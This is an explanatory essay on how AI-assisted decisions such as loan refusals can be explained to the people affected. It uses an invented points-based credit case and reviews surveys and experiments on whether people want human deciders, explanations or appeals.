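# Explaining AI decisions to the people they affect: whether people want a human who can explain, and what an explanation requires

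## What it means to explain an AI decision

To explain an AI decision is to tell someone why a particular decision, made with the help of an artificial intelligence system, came out as it did. Banks, employers, landlords and public agencies use such systems to score or sort applications, and the people they turn down often want to know why. An *affected person* is someone an organisation makes a decision about with the help of an AI system. That organisation is the *deployer*, and whoever built the system, often a separate company, is the *provider*.

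In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan, and a computer model adds up points. Every applicant starts with 40, gains 1 for each €2,000 of yearly income and 2 for each year in the current job, and loses 8 for each payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends at 55 points or more. She earns €30,000, has spent one year in her job and has one missed payment on file, so her score is 40 + 15 + 2 − 8 = 49. After a case worker looks at the score, lets it stand and sends a refusal, four people ask why.

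The applicant wants to know what counted against her and what she can do about it. She can't learn either from her score of 49. If the bank tells her that the missed payment lowered her score from 57 to 49, she can check whether that payment was the phone company's mistake. In a real case in Germany, Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, reported in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose automated system had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not answer adequately. Thomas Fuchs, the authority's head, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons intelligibly.

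The case worker knows lending but not modelling, and has a different problem, which is deciding whether to follow the score. It helps to know what the score leaves out. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a parallel from the courts. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending, does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. The case worker is also not the applicant's advocate. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) points out that people who process loan, job or housing applications have relatively weak legal duties to act in the applicant's interest.

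The engineer wants to know whether the model works as intended and treats the single loan mostly as a test case. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) explains one refused rental application in two ways. The applicant learns that she has no rental history and could build one. The engineer gets the coefficients of an equation, enters the applicant's data and sees that the resulting probability is below the cut-off. Both explanations are true, but neither would be much use to the other reader.

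The regulator is concerned with all applicants, not only this one, and asks whether the bank may use these criteria and whether it checked. In a review of consumer lending, Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), found that some lenders had never assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality and anti-discrimination law. Some had not kept the documents behind a credit assessment for as long as the loan ran.

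*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the audiences for explanations along the same lines. It rates developers high on technical knowledge and low on knowledge of the field in which the model is used, and bankers and doctors the reverse. It rates auditors in the middle on both, and customers and patients low on both. Roles can overlap, since a developer may also audit, but the groups differ enough that one document will rarely serve everybody. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, goes further and argues that a text counts as an explanation only if it works for a particular person, given what that person already knows and is trying to do.

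### How it works, why this case, and whether it was right

People run together three answers to "why was I refused?", and a bank can give any one of them without the others.

A general explanation, which engineers call a global explanation, describes how the system works for everyone. In the invented case, it is the points table, which the bank could print on a leaflet before anybody applied. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare this to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake, without referring to a particular falling object or cake.

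A case-specific explanation, which engineers call local, accounts for one outcome. Doshi-Velez and colleagues reserve the word "explanation" for this, and hold that a useful one answers at least one of the following questions:

- What were the main factors? For the applicant, a short time in her job and a missed payment.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Without the missed payment, yes. With a pay rise of €2,000, no: she would have had 50 points.
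- Why did two similar cases end differently? A neighbour with the same income and the same missed payment, but four years in the job, reaches exactly 55 and gets the loan.

Software can produce explanations of a particular decision. *Feature attribution* assigns each input a share of the model's output. A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A general explanation of the model cannot replace either. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that income may carry half the weight across all applicants, while credit history settles one particular case.

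The points table leaves out the case worker, who could have departed from the model's score before the bank refused the loan. Even a perfect account of the 49 points would not explain why the case worker accepted the score. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations, advises that where a human has a meaningful part in a decision, the organisation should also explain how and why that person reached a judgement using the AI output.

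The third answer is a *justification*, which gives the reasons a decision is right under the rules that apply. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe the actual decision-making process. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, describe it as an account in terms of purpose, whereas an explanation in the narrower sense is an account of a mechanism.

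*Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, published by AlgorithmWatch, describes a Finnish case in which a decision could be explained clearly and was still unlawful. The credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a man a loan because of a score that used his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. This is a very clear explanation of his case, but it was also evidence against the company, and a tribunal found multiple discrimination. FIN-FSA later told banks that they may use legally prohibited criteria only where the law itself justifies the different treatment.

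Górski thinks a refused borrower should get a justification. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired. A judge who relied on an expert witness may not simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score is in the same position. This argument is persuasive that some information, such as a list of coefficients, is useless to a borrower, but less persuasive if it means that the process can stay hidden. Svea Ekonomi could presumably have written a respectable letter about the risk of default without the man learning that his sex had lowered his score. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* similarly warns that heavy reliance on justification can turn into persuasion. A borrower who wants to know whether the bank treated her properly needs the actual reasons for the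 decision as well as reasons that would justify it.

Researchers use the key terms in different ways. Broniatowski uses "explanation" for the engineer's account of the mechanism and "interpretation" for what the output means to the applicant. Miller treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while Gyevnar and colleagues distinguish between them. A safer term for what most engineers want is *technical interpretability*, the degree to which specialists can trace how a model turns inputs into outputs.

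### Models people can read, and models explained afterwards

The invented points table has high technical interpretability. Anyone can work through it by hand, and the calculation is also the explanation. Older credit scoring worked roughly like this, which made it fairly easy to give reasons. US lenders have to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and with a points table they can find those reasons in its lines.

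In the 1970s and 1980s, AI programs called expert systems applied rules that people had written by hand, and could list the rules behind any result. But *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that listing the rules proved inadequate, and that developers began to add arguments for why a decision made sense.

Systems that learn from data do not rely on written rules. A neural network may pass an application through many layers of calculation, in which no single step corresponds to "she missed a payment". Rudin calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. By that definition, even the points table is a black box to the applicant if the bank will not show it to her. The usual remedy for complexity is to keep the model and use a second method to produce an explanation afterwards, often a simpler model that imitates the original.

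Rudin objects that the imitation cannot be perfect. If it matched the original model everywhere, the bank could use it instead. An imitation that agrees with the model in nine cases out of ten gives a wrong explanation in the other one, and the applicant cannot tell whether hers is wrong. An imitation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model produced them. Criminal records correlate with race in the data Rudin has worked with, so an imitation could reproduce a reoffending score by using race even if the score itself used only age and past offences. Such an imitation would have very little *faithfulness*, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output.

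Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models from the start. She argues that for data such as income and payment history, simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones, though she grants that deep learning does much better at tasks like recognising images. Her objection applies most strongly to explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower claim about a black box can be exactly true. For example, the bank can delete the missed payment, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Even with a readable model, somebody still has to tell the applicant which line of the table matters to her. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying explanation methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible account added afterwards automatically meets the recipient's need.

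Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can assess an application and also write the applicant a fluent account of the reasons for the result. Those reasons are another output of the model, and they may not match what produced the decision.

### What "a human who can explain" might mean

Suppose the applicant rings the bank and asks for a human who can explain the refusal. She could be after any of four things.

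| What she may want | What the bank would have to provide | What she might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A human decision | A person who weighs the application and decides | Reasons, or a second look |
| A human reviewer | A person who checks the model's output and can change the decision | Reasons, or any contact with that person |
| A human messenger | A person who delivers the decision and listens to her | True reasons, or any prospect of a change |
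| Reasons from any source | An accurate account of why the bank refused, whether from a person, a letter or a screen | Human contact, or any prospect of a change |

Correcting an AI decision, justifying it and delivering it call for different staff with different powers. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal study of why rule-makers put people into automated processes, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify the result needs insight into how the machine reached it, but not the power to change it. A messenger may have neither, like a doctor who delivers momentous news that an algorithm alone has produced. The doctor's presence may matter a good deal to the patient, but it may also leave the patient believing that a doctor made the judgement.

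A *human explainer*, in the full sense, is a person at the deployer who can tell the affected person the true reasons for a decision. This person need not have the power to correct a wrong decision. *Contestability* is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. It depends on a reviewer with the authority to change the decision, and usually on an explanation too, because it is hard to dispute reasons that nobody has disclosed.

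Scholars disagree about whether the human decision belongs on the list in its own right. Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the stronger version, a decision about a person's life is more humane simply because a human took part in it, and no letter, however good, could make up for the lack of one. In the weaker version, which they find more palatable, the human matters because of what they do, such as noticing unusual circumstances or giving the person a chance to answer back. If the weaker version is right, something other than a human decision-maker could conceivably do these things.

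In practice, an applicant can easily get one of these things without the others. If the missed payment was the phone company's mistake, a sympathetic person who knows only that "the system declined it" can't help her find that out. An accurate automated letter would show her where to look. To get the loan, she would then need a reviewer with the authority to correct the file and reverse the refusal, but she might never have to speak to that reviewer.

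## What people say they want: polls, and studies that make them choose

Someone refused a loan might want a human to make the decision, a reviewer who can change it, somebody to talk to, or only the reasons. Pollsters rarely ask about these separately. In October and November 2024, NatCen, a British social research organisation, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two research bodies that study AI. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's report on the results, *How do people feel about AI?*, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, 37% thought humans rather than computers should decide, and 8% thought accuracy mattered more than an explanation.

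These look like three separate groups, but they add up to 107%. The wording of the question shows how they overlap.

### The four answers in the British survey

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2023) describes the first round of the survey, in 2022/23. In that round, researchers first told people that many AI systems aim to make decisions faster and more accurately than a human can, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system reached a decision. They then asked people which of the four statements below best matched their opinion.

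| Statement | 2022/23 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Making the most accurate AI decision is more important than providing an explanation" | 10% | 8% |
| "In some circumstances an explanation should be given", even if the AI decision is then less accurate | 26% | at most 30% |
| "An explanation should always be given", even if all AI decisions are then less accurate | 22% | 25% |
| "Humans, not computers, should always make the decisions" and should "be able to explain them to the people affected" | 31% | 37% |

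Two of the 2024 figures come from subtraction. The 37% who chose the last statement also want explanations, so the 62% must include them, which leaves 25% for the third statement. Subtracting the 62% and the 8% who chose accuracy from the total leaves no more than 30% for the second statement and people who did not know. This assumes that people again picked a single answer, as in the first round. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* gives 31% instead of 37% for the last statement. This may be a slip, since 31% was the first-round figure, but even 31% would have to lie mostly within the 62% to leave room for the second statement.

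The Ada Lovelace Institute's conclusion that the public strongly prefers explanations to accuracy is stronger than the answers support. About a quarter of people said outright that they would accept less accurate AI in return for always getting an explanation. The 37% chose a statement that does not mention accuracy. Some of them may have been willing to give up accuracy, since the introduction had just told them that AI often aims to be more accurate than humans, but others may have doubted that it is.

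The last statement also combines two preferences, that a human makes the decision and that the decision can be explained. People who want a human to decide but don't care about the reasons would probably choose it, and so would people who mainly want reasons and assume that only a human can give them. No statement fits people who are happy for the AI to decide as long as a member of staff can explain the result. The 37% therefore can't be read as the share of people who want a human explainer.

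People aged 18 to 34 most often said that an explanation should sometimes be given, while those aged 55 and over most often said that humans should make the decisions and be able to explain them.

In a separate question, people chose what would make them more comfortable with AI, and could pick as many answers as they liked. Laws and regulations came first, at 72%. Appeals "to a human specialist" followed at 65%, and information on how AI "made a decision about you" at 61% (Sippy, Margetts and colleagues 2025, in *BSA 42*). The appeals answer combines a human with the chance of a different result. The information answer doesn't mention a human, and a different answer covered how AI systems work in general, so the 61% is the closest the survey comes to measuring demand for case-specific explanations alone.

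At least 26% of people must have ticked both appeals and information, because 65% and 61% add up to 126%. The real overlap is probably larger. Nobody had to choose between the two, so the four-point gap is not good evidence that people care more about appeals than about reasons.

Most people were also unfamiliar with the systems they were asked about. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. When the researchers described the loan system and offered a list of possible worries, many people worried about how the lender would reach its decision: 59% about whether the system would account for individual differences, 57% about overreliance on technology and 54% about transparency. Given a list of possible benefits, 44% expected the system to discriminate less than banking professionals do and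 41% expected less human error.

### Polls on who should decide

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults about AI's role in hiring, lending, parole, university admissions and deciding who should get a medical procedure first. For each of these, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% did not want AI involved at all.

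Some respondents would let AI assist with a decision but not make the final call: 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. The invented bank could say that its model only assists, since a case worker looked at the score before letting it stand. But respondents who accept assistance may be picturing a case worker who weighs the whole application, and the poll question doesn't specify how much the case worker must weigh for the AI to count as only assisting.

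The survey also covered disclosure, a much smaller demand. About three-quarters of Americans wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed. A bank could meet this demand with one line in its refusal letter, without telling the applicant about the missed payment.

The American figures of 45% to 54% and the British figure of 37% don't show that Americans are warier of AI, because the questions are too different to compare. American respondents considered specific decisions such as parole, while the British question was about AI decisions in general and offered three answers that left the AI in place.

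People also prefer human deciders when they have to choose between a human and an algorithm. In a study published in 2025, researchers asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved some serious risk. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. The researchers then gave some participants a short account of the human's expertise, which increased that majority by only 3 percentage points. A short account of the data behind the algorithm reduced it by 11 points, and both accounts together reduced it by 8.

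A fairly small part of the preference for humans seems to come from not knowing what data the algorithm uses. The information people received was general, closer to a leaflet about the bank's model than to an explanation of one refusal. It may have reassured them that the algorithm was competent without making them feel able to question its decisions. People who had already had good experiences with algorithms reacted more strongly to the information and tended to switch to preferring the algorithm. That is a correlation, though, and people who already like algorithms may also be more likely to remember good experiences with them.

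### When an explanation costs accuracy

These answers don't show how much people would give up for an explanation. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, examined this in seven studies with 2,475 participants in the US and UK. They told participants that an AI is explainable if its decision "can be explained in non-technical terms". They call this interpretability, but it means that a lay person could understand the decision, not that specialists can trace the calculation.

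In the first study, 170 Americans rated how important it was that AI be explainable in twenty uses, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant moderately important, the median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures.

Half of the participants read that the AI only made recommendations to a human, and the other half read that it decided on the human's behalf. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, which suggests that people still want an explanation when a human has the final say. But with 170 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

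The next two studies repeated the exercise with 258 Americans and 246 Britons, in samples matched to the population by age, gender and race. The researchers replaced "explainable" with "understandable", and the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. People rated understanding about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and nearly 0.6 points more important where the AI was allocating something scarce.

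High stakes and scarcity tend to go together in real life, so a fourth study separated them. Its 84 participants considered five uses of AI: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing which standby passengers get a seat. The researchers described each with high or low stakes and with high or low scarcity. High stakes and high scarcity independently increased the importance of an explanation, by 0.85 and 0.49 points respectively.

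In the fifth study, 261 Americans rated the importance of an explanation for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never went below 3.72. Up to this point, the results agree well with the British survey. People think explanations are important, and they think so almost as strongly when the system is more accurate.

In the last two studies, participants traded off accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "completely explainable" but "not at all accurate". Zero was the midpoint, and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. The average was −0.36 among 112 participants in the sixth study and −0.32 among 1,344 in the seventh, which used another sample matched to the US population.

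People leaned further towards accuracy when more was at stake or the resource was scarce. Those same conditions had made them rate explanations as more important. In the sixth study, high stakes moved the average by 0.42 towards accuracy and scarcity moved it by 0.30. In the seventh, each participant saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, so they could not compare combinations. The effects fell to 0.28 and 0.15, which Nussberger and colleagues call extremely small.

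The polls are consistent with the studies that make people choose. A patient can think it very important to understand a diagnosis and still prefer a correct diagnosis that nobody can explain. Understanding and accuracy both matter more when the stakes are high.

The lean towards accuracy was also small. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the scale, so many answers must have fallen on the explainable side. It's a little surprising that the lean wasn't stronger, because the explainable end of the scale described a system that was not accurate at all, which would be a bad way to allocate vaccines.

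The researchers also describe a possible bias in the opposite direction, toward accuracy. They had told participants that a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, and they think the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy more attractive. Participants can immediately picture the harm from a mistaken refusal, but the harm from an unexplained refusal takes longer to picture, and the instructions included nothing similar to bring it to mind.

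### What changes when people have five days

The people in these studies each answered a single questionnaire. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes a slower method, the citizens' jury, in which a small group meant to reflect the general public considers a policy question before voting on it. Two UK juries, each with 18 people, sat for five days. For each of four scenarios, two in healthcare and two outside it, they compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability, then voted for the one they preferred.

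The jurors favoured accuracy over explanation in healthcare but not in the other scenarios, so it is hard to say that the public simply prefers one or the other. The result also doesn't quite fit the idea that higher stakes push people towards accuracy, because decisions outside healthcare can have very high stakes.

A better explanation may be that people can do more with reasons in some cases than in others. A patient whose scan shows cancer needs the scan to be right, and usually can't improve the result by arguing with it. A refused borrower may be able to correct a record, pay off a debt or show that the lender broke the law. The UK survey is consistent with this: 41% worried about transparency when AI assessed cancer risk from a scan, compared with 54% for both loans and welfare benefits. The comparison is rough because the researchers tailored each list of worries to the technology,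 but people are unlikely to think cancer matters less than a loan, so importance probably doesn't explain the gap.

Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate what share of the public holds a view, and five days of discussion makes them unlike the public, most of whom have never heard of AI in lending. Polls are better evidence of how common a first reaction is, but the juries show more about what people conclude after considering a particular case. A legislator and a bank designing its refusal letters might reasonably want different kinds of evidence.

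### How much accuracy would people give up?

Nobody has a good estimate of how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. The British statements mention less accurate decisions without specifying how much less accurate, and the slider's range includes a useless system. Real choices usually involve a smaller difference in accuracy. Suppose the invented bank can choose between an opaque model that gets 900 of every 1,000 applications right and a readable one that gets 880 right. The readable model makes 20 more mistakes. Some people who would move a slider towards accuracy might accept those extra mistakes, and some who told a pollster that they always want an explanation might not.

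The final count may also be lower than 20 extra mistakes, because applicants can use explanations to challenge errors. The applicant who learns that a missed payment lowered her score can show that the phone company recorded it wrongly. If explanations help the bank find and reverse 20 wrong refusals that it would otherwise have missed, the readable model ends up level with the opaque one. This depends on the bank having someone who can change decisions, and on applicants having the time and confidence to complain. Even so, asking people to choose between explanation and accuracy can mislead them about what they would give up. In medicine, a patient may be much less able to spot the error, which would be another reason for the juries to treat healthcare differently.

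The bank may not have to give up any accuracy to use a model it can explain. Rudin argues that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on data like the bank's, such as income and payment history. Nussberger and colleagues accept that interpretability does not always reduce accuracy, and they describe a Covid-19 vaccine programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a relatively simple formula that people had written by hand. Someone who agrees in a survey to give up explanations for accuracy has agreed only on the condition that accuracy improves, and should probably want evidence that it would.

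People may also misjudge how useful an explanation would be. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes experiments with people who, like deployers, have to make decisions using an AI's assessment. In one, participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and stated what they would pay. The researchers concluded that people ask for too few explanations because they don't foresee how an explanation will combine with what they already know. For example, a lender who knows that the applicant was studying would interpret the employment gap differently.

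The same could well be true of applicants, who know more about their own lives than the bank does. The woman with the missed payment may not see much value in an explanation until she hears that she was refused because of the phone company's record. If so, polls taken before people are refused would understate the demand for explanations. The experiments did not test this, but they did find that some deciders avoided explanations because these might have made them confront discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When the researchers replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the financial incentive had almost no effect on this avoidance.

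### Who answers

Differences in sampling explain some of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. NatCen drew its UK sample from its own randomly recruited panel, and interviewed 222 people by phone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. About two-thirds of them had low digital skills. Among people with low digital skills, 69% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, compared with 68% of people on low incomes and 63% of the public.

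The Rutgers researchers used an online panel with quotas, which is not a random sample, and weighted the answers to match the population. Nussberger and colleagues recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people take part in studies for pay. Even the samples they matched by age, gender and race included only people comfortable enough online to sign up. Recruiting this way can easily miss older people who struggle with online forms, and they may want a human at the bank more than most people do.

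Attitudes to some uses of AI also differ by political leaning. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern about a use of AI from the benefit they saw in it, giving a score from −3 to +3. For welfare eligibility, the most left-wing third of the UK sample averaged −0.6 and the most right-wing third +0.2. For detecting cancer, the two groups were almost identical, at +1.3 and +1.4. A national average for "AI decisions" can therefore hide political differences over particular uses.

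But sampling can't explain why Nussberger and colleagues found strong support for explanations in one study and a lean towards accuracy in another, because they recruited both samples on the same website and matched them in the same way. The question had changed, so that in the second study an explanation meant lower accuracy, whereas in the first it didn't.

### The choices nobody offered

Suppose the invented bank has refused the applicant, and four things could happen next, with the model equally accurate in each case. She could get an automated letter with the true reasons. An employee could phone her and give the same reasons. An employee could phone and listen to her, but have no reasons to give. Or a reviewer with the power to reverse the refusal could look at her case again and tell her only the result.

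None of the polls here had people rank these four, though a ranking would reveal a good deal about whether they want an explanation, a human or a chance to appeal. The British survey combines a human decision and an explanation in one answer, and a human and an appeal in another. The American and six-country surveys compare human with algorithmic deciders, but don't show whether people like human deciders because they expect to be able to talk to them. The slider and jury studies vary how explainable the AI is but not who gives the explanation.

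The first of the seven studies comes closest to separating the wish for a human decision-maker from the wish for an explanation. In it, people wanted an explanation about as much when a human made the final decision as when the AI did. That counts against the idea that a human decision is enough by itself, but it does not show whether the applicant would rather hear the reasons from a person or read them in a letter.

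## Experiments on who decides and what reasons are given

An experiment can show whether people want a human or an explanation, which a poll question that offers both together can't. Researchers write a short account of one decision, usually a refusal, in several versions that differ in a single respect, and give each reader one version at random. For an invented loan application, half of the readers might learn that a case worker refused the applicant and half that a computer did. If the two groups give clearly different fairness ratings, the difference very probably comes from who made the decision. Researchers can test the effect of a reason, a human review or a right of appeal in the same way, by adding or removing it.

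These ratings cover several kinds of fairness. *Informational fairness* is people's sense that the organisation adequately explained the process and its result. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) measures it with statements such as "I understand the process by which the decision was made". *Procedural fairness* is people's sense that the process itself was fair. Researchers ask whether the affected person could present their case and influence the result, whether the process was consistent, unbiased, accurate and ethical, and whether anyone could correct a mistake. Some studies also ask whether the outcome was fair or how respectfully the organisation treated the person.

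All of these are perceptions. Anyone who believes they understand the process will agree that they understand it, including people who are wrong.

### Five kinds of refusal letter

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three letters in which a public body rejected a person's request. An asylum seeker in Cologne had asked to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived. A mother had applied for a place for her daughter at three bilingual daycare centres near home. A graduate had applied for a master's degree in psychology.

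Half of the participants read letters signed by an official called Meyer. The other half read that the decision was made "completely automatically and without human involvement". Each letter gave one of four kinds of reason, or none. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the person, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings.

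| Reason in the letter | Example from the daycare case | Points added, human decider | Points added, automated decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The allocation follows "the applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Abstract rule | It depends on "the capacities of the selected daycare facilities" | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | "If you had considered bilingual daycare facilities further away", you could have had an offer | 0.74 | 1.10 |
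| Causal | "There is currently no daycare place available" at the centres you chose | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The points are increases over a letter with no reason, across all three cases. The counterfactual and causal letters also included the abstract rule, so part of their effect may come from it. They still added about twice as many points as letters with an empty or abstract reason when a human decided, and more than twice as many when the decision was automated. Participants did not clearly prefer causal reasons to counterfactual ones overall, though they did in the daycare case.

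When no reason was given, human decisions averaged 3.2 and automated ones 2.7. Reasons about the individual case cut the gap from 0.58 points to about 0.2. In the university and refugee cases, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from chance. In the daycare case, human decisions still scored 0.26 points higher with causal reasons and 0.36 points higher with counterfactual ones.

Automated decisions with individual reasons averaged about 3.8, and human decisions with an empty or abstract reason about 3.6. The difference is small, and Henning and Langenbach do not report a test of it, but it suggests that people place little value on a human decider who gives them only boilerplate.

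The experiment may even overstate the preference for humans. The automated letters stated that no human had taken part, while the human letters just had a signature at the bottom, so only the automated letters drew attention to who had made the decision.

None of the letters was popular. Even human decisions with causal reasons averaged about 4, the middle of the scale.

### Why explanations may help the machine more

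*Rejected by an AI?* (2025) tested whether the same pattern holds in hiring. In the study, 921 people in Austria imagined applying to be a senior marketing manager, having an unpleasant interview with overly personal questions, and getting a rejection email. Either a human recruiter or an AI chatbot conducted the interview and chose who went through to the second round. Half of the emails gave no reason. The others explained that the top candidates had at least 15 years of relevant experience, senior management experience, and knowledge of the industry.

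The researchers expected an explanation to help more when it came from a human, because distrust of AI would weaken the effect of the chatbot's explanation. Instead, the chatbot's explanation helped more on two of the four measures. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the rated fairness of the outcome by 0.34 points and the rating of how the company had treated the applicant by 0.55. The recruiter's explanation raised outcome fairness by only 0.05, which could easily be chance. For the fairness of the process and willingness to recommend the company, the difference between recruiter and chatbot was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

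An AI rejection with an explanation and a human rejection without one both averaged 2.18 for outcome fairness. Explanations improved applicants' ratings slightly, but the ratings stayed low. Applicants rated the human recruiter who gave an explanation highest on every measure, yet none of those averages exceeded 2.32.

One possible reason machines gain more is that people already assume a human had reasons. They can imagine an official looking through the daycare list or a recruiter comparing CVs, but they may have little idea what a computer did until somebody tells them. Neither experiment tested this directly. If this is right, people prefer human deciders partly because they want decisions they can make sense of.

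The preference for humans can also disappear or reverse. In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) gave 200 people the same detailed explanation of a refused loan and analysed 196 of the responses. The explanation listed the applicant's details, ranked eleven factors by importance and described three changes that would each have led to approval, such as a co-applicant income of at least $800 a month. Half the participants read that an automated system had made the decision and was explaining it. The other half read that a human had made the decision and a company representative was explaining it.

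Informational fairness averaged 3.68 out of 5 for the automated system and 3.47 for the human, although Schoeffer and colleagues had expected the human to do better. Ratings of trustworthiness did not differ significantly. Only participants who knew more about AI clearly favoured the automated system. The average age was 26 and 42% were students, so an older sample might well have answered differently. Still, the result fits the German one reasonably well, in that the human has little advantage left when everyone gets detailed reasons.

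Chao and Choi (2026) found a larger exception in six experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants imagined a dispute at work with a bonus or promotion at stake, such as one with a colleague who had taken credit for their work. When the decision went their way, they thought it fair whether a person or an AI made it. When it went against them, they thought it fairer if an AI made it, because they saw the AI as unemotional and therefore impartial. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded them that algorithms often replicate human biases.

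This seems to contradict the experiments on public bodies and hiring. Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues also found, across four studies, that people in the role of job applicants rated recruitment by algorithm as less fair than recruitment by humans, whether or not an algorithm helped the humans. The setting probably explains much of the disagreement. An employee in a dispute may suspect the manager of having a favourite, while a mother has no obvious reason to think that the official allocating daycare places dislikes her. Whether people want a human or a machine may depend on whether they worry more that a machine will overlook something about them or that a human will hold something against them.

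### Explanations, appeals and oversight

The refusal letters in Germany and Austria didn't offer a review or an appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied both, in a case close to the invented one. Kim applies online for a bank loan and gets a refusal by email a few hours later. Each of 267 participants read one of 24 versions, which combined four features:

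- **Explanation:** either only a list of the information Kim had supplied, or also the weight of each item and the changes that would have led to approval.
- **Human oversight:** either none, or a bank employee who checks the decision if the algorithm's confidence is low.
- **Appeal:** none, an objection with new information that goes back to the same decider, or a completely new decision by a different human, who uses the information already on file.
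- **Stakes:** a loan for a house or for a holiday.

Yurrita and colleagues chose the explanation using a preliminary study of 58 people, 43% of whom preferred the combination of weights and possible changes to four alternatives. When asked what they would want to contest, 28 people named the factors behind the decision or their weights, and ten named the use of AI itself.

In the main experiment, explanations substantially raised informational fairness, and the right to appeal substantially raised procedural fairness. Explanations accounted for 22% of the variation in informational fairness that the other features left unexplained, and the right to appeal accounted for 14% of the corresponding variation in procedural fairness. The stakes did not noticeably change either effect.

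Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it made one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. In exploratory analyses, participants rated the process as slightly less consistent and more prone to bias when a human oversaw it.

But when Yurrita and colleagues asked participants what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 still suggested more human involvement, whether or not their version included oversight. Forty-seven wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a human. Another 47 mentioned the advantage of a fast decision without a human.

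These answers are compatible with the null result if people had in mind a different human from the one in the experiment. That employee was there for quality control and would look at Kim's application only if the algorithm was unsure. Participants couldn't tell whether anyone had looked at it, and Kim couldn't talk to the employee. A bank could reasonably conclude from this experiment that occasional checks behind the scenes won't satisfy people, but not that people don't care about human involvement.

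The appeal results bear on whether people want a human reviewer or just another chance. Both kinds of appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness, by amounts that did not differ significantly, although only one guaranteed a new human decision. But the appeals also differed in that Kim could add information only when appealing to the same decider, so participants may have valued the new information in one case and the new person in the other. In an exploratory comparison, they rated the process as more ethical when a different human would decide again.

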